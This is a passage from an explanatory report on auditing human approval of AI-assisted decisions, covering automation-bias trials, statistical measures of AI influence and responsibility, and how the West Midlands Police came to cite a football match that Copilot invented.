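Real officers also disagree with each other. Suppose two officers working without AI differ on 8% of files, and approved decisions differ from blind ones on 12%. Only the extra four percentage points could be due to the approval process, and with 100 files in each comparison, the margin of error on that difference is about eight points either way.

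### Seeded errors

Planting mistakes is a cheaper way to collect informative cases. The office puts 40 files with known errors in their summaries among the real ones, and intercepts the resulting letters before anyone receives them. If officers catch 10, the detection rate is 25%. The Wilson score interval, a standard formula that works well for small samples, gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result:

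$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.25$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$ (the value for 95% confidence), the interval runs from about 14% to 40%.

This result helps to interpret the 2% override rate. If officers also catch a quarter of the 50 real errors, 12 or 13 of their 20 overrides are correct and the other seven or eight reject good recommendations. About 45 wrong decisions then remain, five fewer than if the AI had decided alone. At the bottom of the interval, officers catch only seven errors and leave 56 wrong decisions, which is worse than the AI alone. At the top, they catch 20 and leave 30. Forty seeded errors are therefore too few to show whether officers improve on the AI. If they caught 100 of 400, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 29%, which would be barely enough to show that they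 do.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. A wage with an extra zero is easier to spot than a missing letter, which leaves nothing odd on the screen, so the planted errors should copy mistakes that the AI has actually made. The calculation also assumes that the 40 attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If four officers saw ten planted errors each, one could have caught all ten and the other three none, and the overall catch rate of 25% would not match any officer's own rate. The auditor should also count rejections of correct files, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

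### What happened when researchers made the AI wrong

Several recent trials amount to seeded-error tests on doctors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

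Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than people did without its advice. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 said they had noticed.

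Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise. This didn't improve accuracy overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's had not become less accurate, so the AI's answers were leading them to change correct ones. But they had become less confident in their initial answers, and this happened sooner than their trust in the AI fell. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted a system with a reported accuracy of 96%.

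The last block is the hardest to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. They can't tell whether the mismatch or the bad advice did more damage. Real systems may fail more gradually, and doctors usually know more about a patient than one heart sound.

The override rate changed even though most participants noticed nothing. In the last block, every correct answer meant rejecting the AI's advice, so they rejected it 58% of the time. In the first block they can't have rejected it more than about 29% of the time, or their accuracy would have been below 81%, so the rate at least doubled. A hospital that monitored the rate across all its doctors might detect a failing AI before most of the doctors noticed, which fits Schlicker and colleagues' suggestion that hospitals and developers are better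 placed than busy doctors to find malfunctions.

In most other trials, expertise also gave only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

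Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to spot its errors. Half received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the result shows that such training doesn't prevent automation bias.

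The main evidence on the other side comes from *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a paper from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. It reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, but that medical students deferred to the AI more. Students made up over a third of the participants in the heart-sound trial, though Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results. An office can't safely assume that its own staff resemble either group, so it has good reason to run a seeded-error test.

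### Comparing the remedies

Of the remedies considered here, making officers judge first has been tested most directly, and the heart-sound trial is substantial evidence against it. It may still work better for documents than for heart sounds. Wang and colleagues found that an AI summary had less influence on people who had already read the reviews it summarised. An officer who has found the employer's letter can also point to it, whereas a doctor who hears a faint murmur has only an impression to set against the AI. If officers judged every file first, the AI would no longer save time, but judging 50 files first would take only about 33 hours and would leave a record of first judgements for an auditor to compare with the final ones.

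Written reasons are of little use if the AI writes them. An office could instead ask officers to name, in their own words, the document that decided the case. It should ask this for approvals as well as rejections, because requiring reasons only for rejections makes it even easier to agree with the AI.

Approvers need a smaller caseload where they plainly have too little time to read the evidence, as in the benefits office, but that probably isn't sufficient. Participants in the heart-sound trial sat in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked, and most still missed the AI's decline.

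Rotating reviewers might help if officers grow complacent after months with a reliable system, but a newcomer also knows less about how the AI tends to fail, and every officer reads the same summary with the same letter missing. Rotation more clearly helps the auditor, because if the office assigns files at random, a large difference between two officers' override rates reflects the officers rather than their cases.

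Prompt feedback on outcomes looked promising in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Physicians decided whether to give patients a fictitious treatment after an AI had wrongly labelled the patients as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians trusted the labels despite having information that contradicted them. In a second experiment, the treatment didn't work for anyone, and the physicians failed to realise it. An office may need someone to analyse the outcomes and explain them to officers.

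### Accountability for the whole system

Some financial regulators doubt that putting a person in each loop is the right aim. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider it more important to retain overall accountability. The trials largely support them. A senior manager who answers for all 1,000 decisions can pay for tests with seeded errors, watch override rates and switch off a failing system, without relying on a tired officer to notice a pattern while approving individual cases. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that courts defer to US government agencies that audit their AI tools properly, which would give agencies a reason to do this work.

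But the woman who lost her job in March needs someone to read her employer's letter, and a manager accountable for a 5% error rate could call the month a success even if nobody had read it.

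## Measuring how far the AI moved the decision

An officer can weigh the evidence conscientiously and still decide differently than they would have without the AI. To measure that difference, an auditor needs something to compare with the approved decision, such as the officer's own estimate from before they saw the AI's advice, or officers' decisions on similar files without the AI. What the auditor can conclude depends heavily on which of these the office has.

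### Weight of advice

Suppose the office also makes hardship payments and lets the officer set the amount. An officer reads a file and thinks that £60 a week would be right. The AI recommends £100, and the officer settles on £90. Weight of advice expresses the officer's move as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}} = \frac{90 - 60}{100 - 60} = 0.75$$

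A weight of 0 means that the officer didn't move, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the AI's figure in full.

The three figures are usually collected through a procedure researchers call a judge-advisor system, in which a person makes a first judgement, sees the advice and then makes a final judgement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no predictions. For these, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and it is undefined when the person already agreed with the AI, because the formula would divide by zero. An auditor of grants and refusals would therefore take the files where the officer first disagreed with the AI and count how often the officer switched. The study also recorded people's confidence before and after the advice, which can show that the advice affected someone even if their answer stayed the same.

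*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that, even with amounts of money, the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the officer starts at £98, the AI recommends £100 and the officer ends at £95, the weight is −1.5, although all three figures are within £5 of each other.

People often move only part of the way towards an AI's recommendation. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, then showed them a portfolio recommended by an AI and let them revise. Because a portfolio is eleven numbers rather than one, the researchers counted only the part of each revision that pointed towards the recommendation. For example, someone might start with everything in product A, see advice to move half of it to B, and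 end with 60% in A, 20% in B and 20% in C. Multiplying each actual change by the recommended change and adding the results gives (−40 × −50) + (20 × 50) + (20 × 0) = 3,000. Dividing this by the sum of the squared recommended changes, 50² + 50² = 5,000, gives a weight of 0.6.

Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and their weight of advice averaged 0.51. Counting everyone else as zero lowers the average to 0.41. But people who reconsider a decision may change it whatever the AI recommends, so part of that movement might not be due to the advice. Choi and colleagues could isolate the effect of the advice because they had randomly shown some people an aggressive portfolio and others a conservative one. Comparing the two groups cancels out anything that would have moved both alike. Their final portfolios were 37% as far apart as the two recommendations (95% interval 30% to 43%).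 The 37% also differs from the 0.41 because weight of advice divides each person's move by that person's own distance from the advice, whereas the 37% uses the same distance for everyone.

Adding a short rationale to the recommendation made no detectable difference, but in the experiment on moral choices described earlier, only recommendations with a justification had much effect.

A low weight doesn't prove good judgement. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio beat the AI's on both return and risk, and only 3% were right. Those with this mistaken belief moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. The researchers asked about these beliefs afterwards, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

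The most serious limitation of weight of advice is that it needs a judgement from before the AI had any influence, which the benefits office doesn't record. If the office started asking for one after officers had read the AI's summary, the £60 would already be affected by whatever the summary left out, and the 0.75 would cover only the last step. Asking for an early judgement can also change the result, as it did in the heart-sound trial.

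### Random withholding

An auditor without first judgements can compare groups of files instead. Suppose the office takes 2,000 applications and picks half of them at random for officers to decide without the AI. Officers refuse 31% of the applications they decide with the AI and 22% of those they decide without it. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the two refusal rates and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of files, the effect and its 95% interval are:

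$$p_1 - p_0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}} = 0.09 \pm 0.04$$

The AI therefore raised the refusal rate by 9 percentage points (interval about 5 to 13). Because the files were assigned to groups at random, the groups shouldn't differ systematically in anything but the AI.

The auditor has to decide which of the AI's outputs to withhold. An officer without a summary must read the file, so this comparison is between three minutes with the AI and 40 minutes without it, and the 9 points are the effect of the whole arrangement. The comparison also requires about 667 hours of reading. Withholding only the recommendation and the draft letter would take much less time, but it couldn't detect the effect of omitting the employer's letter from the summary, because both groups of officers would read the same summary.

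The 9-point difference measures how much the AI changed decisions, not whether it made them worse. The AI may have led officers to wrongly refuse 90 more people, or it may have spotted income that officers working alone overlooked. It is hard to find out which, because an office can check the people it pays more easily than the people it turned away.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows a way to compare errors with and without the AI without reopening any refusals. Because cases are assigned to the two groups at random, each group should contain about the same number of eligible people. Suppose the office checks its grants and finds 680 eligible people among the 690 it approved with the AI, and 750 among the 780 it approved without it. Officers with the AI must have refused about 70 more eligible people. They also paid 20 fewer ineligible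 people (10 rather than 30), so the AI added about 50 errors overall, give or take sampling error.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a real trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm estimated the risk that an arrested person would miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money. The researchers had a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random subset. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

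| Algorithm's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

When shown the recommendations, the judge imposed bail less often where the algorithm recommended a signature bond and more often where it recommended bail. These two changes almost cancelled out in the total, so an auditor who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the algorithm had no influence. But agreement with the algorithm rose by 5.6 points. Showing the judge the recommendations didn't change the error rate.

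An overall difference can hide influence in this way whenever an AI pushes some decisions one way and some the other. The remedy is to have the AI produce and store a recommendation for every file, including those where nobody will see it, and then compare decisions made with and without the AI's advice on files that received the same recommendation. Opposite effects on different groups of people can also cancel out. An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect but suggestive evidence that the algorithm made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men the algorithm rated as risky.

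The effects in Wisconsin are fairly typical of courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But most of that research concerns risk scores, and an AI that also writes the summary and the reasons has more ways to influence a decision.

### From the group to one applicant

The woman who lost her job in March will want to know whether the AI caused her own refusal. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity that fits her question, the probability of necessity. For a refusal that an officer made with the AI, it is the probability that the refusal would not have happened without the AI:

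$$PN = P(\text{no refusal without the AI} \mid \text{AI used, refused})$$

The trouble is that nobody can observe what the same officer would have done with the same file in the other condition. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much an experiment can reveal anyway. With random assignment, the probability must lie between these bounds:

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

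With refusal rates of 31% and 22%, the lower bound is 0.09 / 0.31 = 0.29 and the upper bound is 0.31 / 0.31 = 1. Counting people shows why the range is so wide. Every applicant belongs to one of four groups, depending on what would happen to them with and without the AI. All three columns below describe 1,000 applicants and fit the experiment perfectly, with 310 refusals with the AI and 220 without it:

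| What would happen to the applicant | AI never turns a refusal into a grant | AI changes some decisions each way | AI changes as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused either way | 220 | 110 | 0 |
| Refused only with the AI | 90 | 200 | 310 |
| Refused only without the AI | 0 | 110 | 220 |
| Granted either way | 690 | 580 | 470 |
| **Probability of necessity** | **0.29** | **0.65** | **1** |

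In the first column, the AI caused 90 of the 310 refusals. In the last column, it caused all 310, but it also prevented 220 refusals that officers would otherwise have made. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it only counts refusals in each group, and each applicant is in only one group.

The office can therefore be confident that the AI caused refusals and still be unable to prove it for any particular applicant. A bigger experiment wouldn't solve this. With 1,000 files in each group, sampling error means the lower bound could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.39. With a million files, the office would know the lower bound almost exactly, but the upper bound would still be 1. Even if the office knew that the first column was correct, it wouldn't know which 90 of the 310 people were affected.

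The probability equals 0.29 only if the AI never turns a refusal into a grant, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. That assumption is hard to believe when the AI recommends grants as well as refusals, and the Wisconsin judge's decisions moved in both directions. It is more plausible for files where the AI recommended refusal, since that advice will rarely persuade an officer to grant.

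Splitting the files by recommendation can also raise the lower bound. The bound is 0.015 for everyone in Wisconsin who received cash bail after the judge saw the algorithm's output, but it rises to (51.6 − 43.3) / 51.6, or 0.16, for those whom the algorithm had recommended for bail. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) argues more generally that partial knowledge of how causes are related can tighten such bounds.

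Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk of an injury before treating it as the cause. Doubling the risk puts the lower bound on the probability of causation at one half, in line with the civil standard of "more probable than not". The AI in the benefits office multiplies the risk of refusal by only 1.4, so the probability that it caused a given refusal could be above or below one half.

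Occasionally, a second kind of data determines the probability of necessity exactly. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the experiment alone gives a lower bound of just 0.125. Records of patients who chose for themselves show 2 deaths among 1,000 who took the drug and 28 among 1,000 who didn't. At the experiment's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The people who didn't take it account for all 28 of those deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1.

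The paper acknowledges that these numbers are contrived. An office could try the same method only if it sometimes let officers choose whether to consult the AI and also ran an experiment. The benefits office puts every file through the AI, so it has no such choices to study.

### Responsibility as unpredictability

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that doesn't require anyone to decide without the AI. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how hard an outcome is to predict:

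$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

If an office refuses half of its applicants, the next outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss and has an entropy of 1 bit. If it refuses everyone, the entropy is 0. Douer and Meyer define a person's share of causal responsibility as the unpredictability that remains when one knows everything the AI contributed, divided by the total:

$$Resp(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y_1, \ldots, Y_m, Y_a, Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

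Here $Z$ is the action taken, $Y_1$ to $Y_m$ are the pieces of information the AI collected, $Y_a$ is its analysis and $Y_s$ is the action it selected. If the AI only gives a recommendation $Y$, the formula becomes $H(Z \mid Y) / H(Z)$. The result is 0 if the AI's output completely determines the decision, and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose the AI recommends refusal in half of all cases, and an officer departs from its advice at random in 10% of cases. The office still refuses half of the applicants, so $H(Z)$ is 1. Given the recommendation, the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47. The officer's share of responsibility is therefore 0.47, even though they might as well have rolled a ten-sided die. Other officers working with the same AI would score as follows:

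| What the officer does | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 |
| Reads every file and agrees every time | 0 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 |
| Reverses 10% at random | 0.47 |
| Reverses only the AI's mistakes (10% of each kind of recommendation) | 0.47 |
| Ignores the AI and tosses a coin | 1 |

Under this measure, everything that can't be predicted from the AI's output counts as the officer's contribution, including noise. Douer and Meyer mean a causal share in the outcome, not blame, and their worked examples assume a rational person with their own information, who departs from the advice for a reason. But an auditor can't assume that an officer is rational when the audit is meant to find out whether the officer was thinking.

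A high score can even go with worse decisions. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested 60 students on a simulated quality-control task. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a classification system. For half of the students, good and defective items had more similar lengths, which made the task harder. When these students worked with an accurate system, they would have had 12% of the responsibility under the best strategy, but they took 46%. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the system.

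A person's proper share also shrinks in the model as the AI improves. In Douer and Meyer's main example, if the AI is more than twice as good as the person at telling two kinds of case apart, a person who makes the best use of it has a share below 20%. An office that required a minimum share from its staff would be asking them to overrule an AI that tells the cases apart better than they do.

The formula also needs many decisions from a period in which neither the officer nor the AI changes, because learning, fatigue or a software update can distort the result. The auditor must include everything the AI contributed. Using only the recommendation and leaving out the summary can overstate the officer's share but never understate it.

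Entropy describes a pattern of decisions, so it can't be computed for one past case. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two substitutes. The first measures how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares the probabilities based on the AI's information alone, the person's information alone, and both combined. The person's share is larger the further the combined probability is from the AI's, relative to its distance from the person's. The second measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given everything the person knew.

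In the paper's example, an alarm system reports a problem, and the alarm alone would make one 72% likely. The operator has strong evidence to the contrary, which alone would put the probability at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. That is much closer to the operator's figure, so the operator's share of the information is 79%. The operator ignores the alarm and turns out to be wrong, but the decision was still entirely reasonable.

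If the officer read only the AI's summary before the refusal in March, the combined probability is the same as the AI's, and the first of these measures puts the officer's share of the information at zero. The measure assumes that people combine information perfectly, so for an officer who did open the file, it would show how much their own reading should have counted rather than how much it did.

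### Tracing contributions through a conversation

If an officer works out a decision in a long exchange with an AI, there may be no single recommendation to withhold or compare with the result. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* introduces CoTrace, a tool that instead traces who shaped each part of the task. CoTrace treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements that the result either meets or fails.

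A language model first divides each message into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting, and labels them as shaping the goal or carrying it out. A second model lists the requirements and notes when someone created, revised or dropped each one. The software then searches for earlier messages with a similar meaning, and the second model judges whether each action in them influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. It scores the strength of the influence from 1 to 5. If a speaker took $n$ actions in one role (shaping or carrying out), and their influence on a requirement scored $s_1$ to $s_n$, the speaker's contribution to that requirement in that role is the total:

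$$\text{contribution} = s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_n$$

Suppose the AI remarks to an officer that income would be the simplest ground for refusal, and the officer replies, "Then use income only." The officer created the requirement, so the officer gets the maximum score of 5 for direct influence. If the judging model gives the AI's remark a 3 for indirect influence, the AI's share in shaping that requirement is 3 out of 8, or about 38%. That share would be zero if the record contained only the officer's instructions.

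The researchers ran CoTrace on 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, from four chat platforms. The AI accounted for nearly all of the execution and for 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. It had a larger share in the details, creating 33% to 47% of the individual requirements in the conversations about writing, data analysis and planning. Someone could therefore truthfully say they had set the direction of a piece of work, even though the AI had settled a third or more of its specifics.

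How people give instructions also affects how much the AI decides. In simulations where a language model played the user, the AI's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user could leave its wishes vague. An officer who types "deal with this one" may be leaving more of the decision to the AI than they realise.

Ten people also planned trips with an AI and rated each party's contribution before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their own conversation. After seeing it, they rated their own part in carrying out the work 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale, and nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. This fits the experiments on unnoticed influence, but ten frequent AI users are a small sample, and they may have adjusted their ratings to match the numbers they were shown.

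One participant objected that CoTrace gave them no credit for execution. They had used the AI's suggestions as a template and chosen among them, and this thinking didn't appear in the log. The log would also miss the thinking of a benefits officer who read a draft carefully, considered the alternatives and clicked "approve". CoTrace can find an AI's contribution in a conversation, but it will tend to underrate an approver whose main contribution is judgement they don't write down.

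CoTrace also relies on an AI to judge an AI's influence. One of its developers checked samples by hand and found that 92% to 97% of the results were valid at each step, but six of the nine mistakes in labelling influence named the wrong author, and authorship is what an investigator wants to know. The choice of judge affects the results even more. With the standard judge, GPT-5.2, CoTrace attributed 37% of requirements to the AI, compared with 77% when the judge was a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced much the same ranking of users' contributions as using GPT-5.2, so strong judges may largely agree.

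The researchers also added random errors to the judge's output, and their main findings survived in at least 86% of trials even when 30% of the labels were open to error. This is reassuring about occasional slips, but random errors partly cancel out, so the test doesn't show that the findings would survive a judge that consistently favours one side. An investigator should therefore run at least two judges on the same log and personally read the disputed passages.

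People can see similar patterns in a good trace and still disagree about what to do. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to review how students had relied on an AI for an assignment. They saw broadly similar patterns in the logs, but for one student's work, one reviewer gave a mark of 0 and the other kept the original 100.

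## Reconstructing an approved decision after it goes wrong

CoTrace needs a complete log of a conversation. Someone investigating a decision after it has gone wrong usually has to work from emails, drafts and memories instead, and some of the best evidence may be lost within weeks.

### The order of work

Suppose the woman who lost her job in March appeals, and the benefits office asks an investigator to find out how the refusal came about. The investigator must first stop people and software from deleting records. They should tell the office in writing to preserve the officer's computer, email and AI accounts and to switch off automatic deletion. They should also ask the developer to keep its logs and the version of the model that ran in March. Personal phones matter too, because an officer who pasted a file into a private chatbot account may have left nothing on the office's systems. All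 this should happen before any interview, because asking an officer about a chatbot warns them that their chat history matters.

The investigator then collects every draft, email and chat. A document's properties are weak evidence of who wrote it. The author field usually shows whose software created the file, copying a file can change its dates, and text pasted from an AI looks like any other text. An email with a draft attached is stronger evidence, because it shows who had those words and when. A chat history is stronger still, because it includes the question as well as the answer. If nobody kept the AI's draft, as happens with some police report-writing software, asking the AI the same question again is a poor substitute, because its answers can vary between runs and the developer may have updated the model.

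The officer should give an account before seeing any of this material. People who have read a log may fit their memory to it, and the investigator then can't tell what they remembered on their own. The investigator should ask about specific actions, including what the officer typed and where a particular paragraph came from. An officer who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine may honestly but wrongly answer "no" to "Did you use AI?" Afterwards, the investigator should show the officer the material and let them explain any mismatch, since logs can be misleading too.

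For each important claim, the investigator's timeline should show when the claim first existed, when each approver saw it, and when they decided. A claim that reached an approver only after the decision can't have caused that decision, although it may have helped to defend it. If a record is missing, the investigator should note which question it would have answered. In the benefits office, the lost summary would have shown that the officer could not have learned about the employer's letter without opening the file.

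### Getting hold of chat histories

An employer can usually read the chats on accounts it provides, but outsiders need a legal route. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including chat histories, through a process called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. Journalists and members of the public can request official records. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used the UK's freedom of information law to obtain some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary.

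People sometimes object that their chats are privileged, or protected by law as confidential legal communications. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff rejected that argument for documents a fraud defendant had created with the chatbot Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, its developer's privacy policy didn't promise confidentiality, and the defendant's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over ChatGPT material, treating it as preparation for the case. Neither ruling binds other courts. Privilege should rarely hinder the reconstruction of an ordinary approval, though, because an officer who asks a chatbot about a benefits file is not preparing for a lawsuit.

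### West Midlands Police and the invented match

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. The city had barred Maccabi's fans from attending. The fullest accounts of how that happened are a report by a cross-party group of MPs, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), and a letter from the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, Cooke's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026).

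The ban had several approvers. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that Birmingham City Council took the decision on the advice of its safety advisory group, which acted on a police recommendation (Hansard, *Wednesday 14th January 2026*, 2026). Such groups bring together the police, the council and others to advise on safety at sports grounds. When the MP Valerie Vaz asked who had signed off the police's part, Mahmood named the chief constable, Craig Guildford, according to Vaz's *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*. The area's elected police commissioner told the MPs that the advisory group was accountable.

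British police run large events through a gold commander, who sets the strategy, and a silver commander, who turns it into a plan. The dates below come from the MPs, Cooke and a letter to the MPs from Guildford (2026):

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager asks Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about Maccabi's last match in the UK, and emails the results to the silver commander |
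| 17 September | The manager briefs the first gold meeting on the result, which is also in the silver commander's plan |
| 1 October | A chief inspector talks to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024 |
| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group orally |
| 8 October | The gold commander recommends that the group review whether away fans should attend |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale |
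| 10 October | The gold commander replies with a letter that contains false claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The group decides that no away fans should attend |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a written police report that mentions the invented match |

According to Copilot, Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match took place. The false answer went through an email, a plan and a meeting before it appeared in a formal report seven weeks later. By then it looked like police intelligence. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence hadn't helped prepare the report.

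The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reports that an independent ethics panel asked on 17 September whether officers would receive training in Copilot. An assistant chief constable replied that a policy already set out its permissible uses and that the force was still analysing its training needs. On the same day, the intelligence manager briefed the gold meeting on a match that Copilot had invented.

### How the origin came out

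At a hearing on 1 December, Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that the West Ham match had never happened (transcript published by UK Parliament). He had been at the last real one, against Chelsea. Guildford admitted the error and put it down to "social media scraping". When an MP, Paul Kohler, suggested that someone had done an AI search, Guildford answered, "No, not at all."

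Kohler asked again on 6 January. In the Home Affairs Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford replies, "We do not use AI", and says that an officer had found the match through a Google search. When the committee's chair asked whether this meant Google's AI function, Guildford said he had been told it was just a search. The new gold commander, Mike O'Hara, also denied that anyone had used AI.

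Cooke's inspectors had meanwhile interviewed 20 people, one of whom told them clearly that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford says he learned this on 9 January, and he then wrote to the MPs to apologise. His later letter explains that a football officer had searched Google and the intelligence manager had also searched with Copilot. The wrong explanation may have reached him because there really had been a Google search.

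The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford hadn't misled it intentionally, but that he had shown "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Someone in the force had disclosed internally by 6 January that AI had been used, and Guildford had known since 1 December that MPs were interested. The MPs questioned senior officers who hadn't done the search and were repeating what others had told them. An investigator would have done better to start with the person who typed the question, and the email of 5 September would have led to that person.

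Other evidence could not be recovered. Nobody recorded the conversation with the Dutch police on 1 October, which the national lead for football policing called the "tipping point" for the ban. The chief inspector took handwritten notes, briefed his commanders orally, typed the notes into an email on 9 October and didn't keep the originals. The Dutch police later disputed much of the force's account, and Cooke couldn't establish what they had told the chief inspector or how he had understood it. Cooke also found that officers had written up other important records long after the events.

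The group's minutes for 7 October also caused confusion, because MPs took the phrase "in absence of intelligence" to mean that the police had recommended a ban without any intelligence. Guildford pointed out that the full sentence was about Aston Villa's fans, who had caused no recent trouble. The council had recorded the meeting, so the MPs could check what officers had told the group.

### How much the AI mattered

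The invented match probably made very little difference to the ban. The police had Copilot's answer on 5 September but were still planning to admit Maccabi's fans on 17 September. They changed their minds after the conversation with the Dutch. The sentence about West Ham didn't mention any disorder, and it reached the advisory group in writing eight days after the group first decided, so at most it helped keep the ban in place.

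It did hide something useful. The national football intelligence system held no record of incidents at Maccabi's earlier matches in the country, and Kohler suggested to Guildford that the lack of a record was the answer. The force filled the gap instead of accepting it. Mann said that 3,000 Maccabi fans had attended the Chelsea match, so the Metropolitan Police should have had a report on it. Anyone who had phoned the Metropolitan Police about West Ham would probably have discovered the mistake and heard about Chelsea.

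The claims about Amsterdam are harder to judge. After seeing confidential evidence, the MPs reported that some of the police's key claims about the disorder there had also come from a Copilot query. Some of these were in the letter of 10 October, six days before the group decided. But the MPs list several doubtful claims in that letter without saying which came from AI, and neither they nor Guildford gives a date for the query. A query run before 8 October could have helped to form the recommendation, but one run on 9 or 10 October, after the chair had asked for a clearer rationale, would have supplied reasons for a recommendation the force had already made.

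People were responsible for many of the other errors, as four claims from the report of 24 October show:

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found | Where it seems to have come from |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 | An estimate by the silver commander, according to Guildford; the Dutch say they mentioned 5,000 officers in Paris |
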